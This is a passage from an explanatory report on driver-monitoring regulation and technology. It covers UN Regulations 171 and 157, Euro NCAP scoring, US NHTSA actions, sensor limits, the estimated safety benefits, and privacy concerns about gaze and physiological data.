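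Later amendments make gaze more important. One set, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), lets some systems skip the request to hold the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the UN adopted another set in June 2026, which extends what the car may do without the driver initiating it and strengthens driver monitoring.

ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) objects that looking ahead does not show that a driver is mentally ready, and that current eye tracking cannot tell whether the driver is thinking about something else. The first objection agrees with the research on gaze concentration. The second is slightly too strong, since Fridman and colleagues distinguished levels of n-back load from video of drivers' eyes. However, nobody has shown that a production camera can do the same for ordinary conversation.

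China's representative asked whether there was evidence that earlier versions of Regulation 171 were safe enough before the UN extended it, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety problems (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026). The chair of the UN working party said it would welcome safety data from any delegation.

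### Signs of life at Level 3

UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 3 systems that keep the car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Since the driver may do other things, the car checks whether the driver is available to take over, not whether they are paying attention. It must find at least two separate signs of availability in the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or pressing a control that only the driver can reach. If it cannot, it gives a warning, and within 15 seconds it must prompt the driver to take over.

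These checks should catch a driver who has fallen asleep or left the seat, but not one who is deep in thought, because that driver still blinks and moves. When the driver takes the wheel after a takeover request, the car must confirm that they are attentive, but it can do this from their gaze or head direction. The request also switches off any films or games on the car's own displays. This rule does not cover phone calls, so the contract call could continue through the takeover.

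The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before it begins to stop by itself. For a planned event, such as mapped roadworks, it must make the request early enough to stop before reaching them. A car that drives at 130 km/h for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the regulation's usual limit, travels about 520 metres before it stops. Because 10 seconds is a minimum, a manufacturer could use a load estimate to give a busy driver longer without breaking the rule.

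### Euro NCAP ratings

Euro NCAP's safety ratings are voluntary, but they can lead manufacturers to do more than the law requires. Drowsiness and distraction alerts were worth 2 points under the old scheme, and Auto Express reported that 25 points would be available for driver monitoring from 2026. For the highest ratings, Euro NCAP expects continuous eye and head tracking, and driver assistance that adjusts its sensitivity based on the driver's state. It gives extra credit for detecting signs of alcohol or drugs.

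Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) defines long distraction by how long the driver looks away from the road. It also includes an on-road evaluation, after which Euro NCAP may withhold points from a feature that drivers would find seriously annoying. The load alarm in the earlier example, which was wrong 78 times an hour, would probably lose points. An earlier roadmap, *Euro NCAP* (2022), as copied to an investors' forum, left detecting stress and cognitive distraction for the "long term".

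### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU distraction rule yet. A 2021 law requires carmakers to fit technology that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits their driving. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, NHTSA missed its 2024 deadline for the detailed rules and now aims to finish them by 2027. Carmakers would then have some time to comply.

In June 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on a plan for a single experiment with a prototype driver monitor. The prototype would combine gaze, lane position, time to collision and physiological measures such as heart rate variability. Many of the simulator studies take a similar approach, but NHTSA's plan is only a research proposal.

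US investigators have had more influence on driver monitoring than US rules. After a fatal Tesla crash in California in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that sensing the driver's force on the steering wheel was a poor way to measure attention. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. NHTSA began investigating the automated driving and driver monitoring in Ford's BlueCruise in April 2024, after two night-time collisions with stationary cars killed three people. BlueCruise tracks the driver's gaze with a camera, so this investigation bears more directly than the Tesla cases on whether gaze checks are enough.

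ETSC points out that US manufacturers must report crashes involving partly automated driving systems to NHTSA, while the EU has no central agency that collects such reports. This makes it harder to find out whether European drivers who crashed had been looking at the road.

### What cars measure today

Volvo's Driver Alert, the first fatigue monitor in a production car, used a forward-facing camera to detect changes in lane position, according to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*. Many later systems detect steering movements typical of a tired driver, and often factor in the time of day and journey length. The EU's separate drowsiness rule, also on EUR-Lex, allows systems to use this kind of indirect evidence. Such evidence is useful only while the driver is steering, which is one reason cars with more automation need a camera facing the driver.

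Sensors in the steering wheel detect whether the driver is holding it. Mütze notes that drivers can fool some of them by hanging a weight on the wheel. Carscoops has reported on Tesla drivers who fooled the cabin camera with a $10 doll's head. A heartbeat would be harder to fake, so a heart sensor might help confirm that someone is in the seat even if it could not measure cognitive load.

No car on sale appears to estimate cognitive load from EEG, ECG or skin conductance, so a supplier that advertises the detection of cognitive distraction is most likely using a camera. Such a claim is plausible because gaze narrows under load, but to show that the product works, the supplier would need to publish results for drivers who were not in the training data, having real conversations on real roads. It would also need to report the number of false alarms per hour and the share of time when sunglasses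 or glare prevented an estimate.

Under the EU rule, manufacturers must give the approval authorities results from repeated tests with human drivers and a list of everything the system measures, but type approval does not make this evidence public. The authorities may use the list only to check the system. The spot check covers only gaze, so a manufacturer could sell an optional cognitive-distraction warning that no independent tester had tried.

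### The safety case for monitoring

The European Commission estimates that distraction causes 10% to 30% of crashes in Europe. It also cites NHTSA figures that link distraction to 16% of fatal crashes and 21% of injury crashes in the US. The true shares may be higher, because investigators often cannot tell what a driver was attending to.

Mütze cites research in which drivers accustomed to assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted when it was on as when they were driving themselves. He also cites a study of everyday driving in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A company that sells a system that encourages drivers to look away therefore has a strong reason to check whether they are watching the road.

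The number of lives the warnings will save is less clear. ERTICO's *Safer cars, safer roads* attributes the Commission's estimate that 25,000 lives could be saved by 2038 to the whole package of safety measures, which also includes automatic braking for pedestrians, though Carscoops attributes it to driver monitoring. A distraction warning could prevent at most the share of crashes caused by distraction, and the present rule covers only long looks at part of the cabin.

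The case for monitoring cognitive load is even weaker, because load predicts poor takeovers less reliably than looking away from the road does. But if an accurate load monitor existed, it would detect high load in drivers who pass every current attention check.

### Who could see the data

The EU distraction rule forbids the system from identifying the driver. The system may keep only the data it needs and must operate as a "closed-loop system". The parent regulation also bars third parties from ever accessing the data and requires the system to delete the data immediately after processing.

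Critics doubt that anyone will enforce this. Privacy advocates complain that regulators have set up no independent audits, according to Carscoops. The site also reports, at third hand from a Belgian broadcaster, that Volvo processes driver-monitoring data on external cloud servers. If so, Volvo would have to explain how its system is a "closed loop" when data leave the car, though the annexes do not define the term. Processing all the data in the car would avoid that question.

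Recording a driver's ECG or EEG would raise greater privacy concerns than recording gaze. A gaze record shows mainly what the driver looked at, whereas an ECG can reveal an irregular heart rhythm and an EEG can show signs of epilepsy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A carmaker might argue that a load score is not health data, but it would be hard to argue this about a stored ECG. The car could avoid storing the ECG, because calculating RMSSD over a minute requires only the last minute of beat intervals, and everything older can be deleted.

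Personal calibration is harder to reconcile with privacy. The car has to store each driver's baseline and identify who is driving, but a distraction warning system is not allowed to recognise the driver from their face or heartbeat. Drivers could select a profile or use their own key, although a borrowed key would load the wrong baseline.

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling data on drivers' location and behaviour without proper consent, and said that insurers had used the data to set prices and refuse cover. The data did not include body signals, but insurers would have an obvious interest in a record of frequent high load. Employers might want it too, for example to compare delivery drivers. Consent offers employees little protection because they may not feel free to refuse.

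Police and courts can already obtain some information about a driver's state. Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to record when they request a takeover and whether they did so because the driver was unavailable. National law governs access to these records. If the car also logged cognitive load, a prosecutor could present a "high" reading from just before a crash as proof that the driver was not paying attention. Only about a quarter of "high" readings from the detector in the earlier example would be correct.
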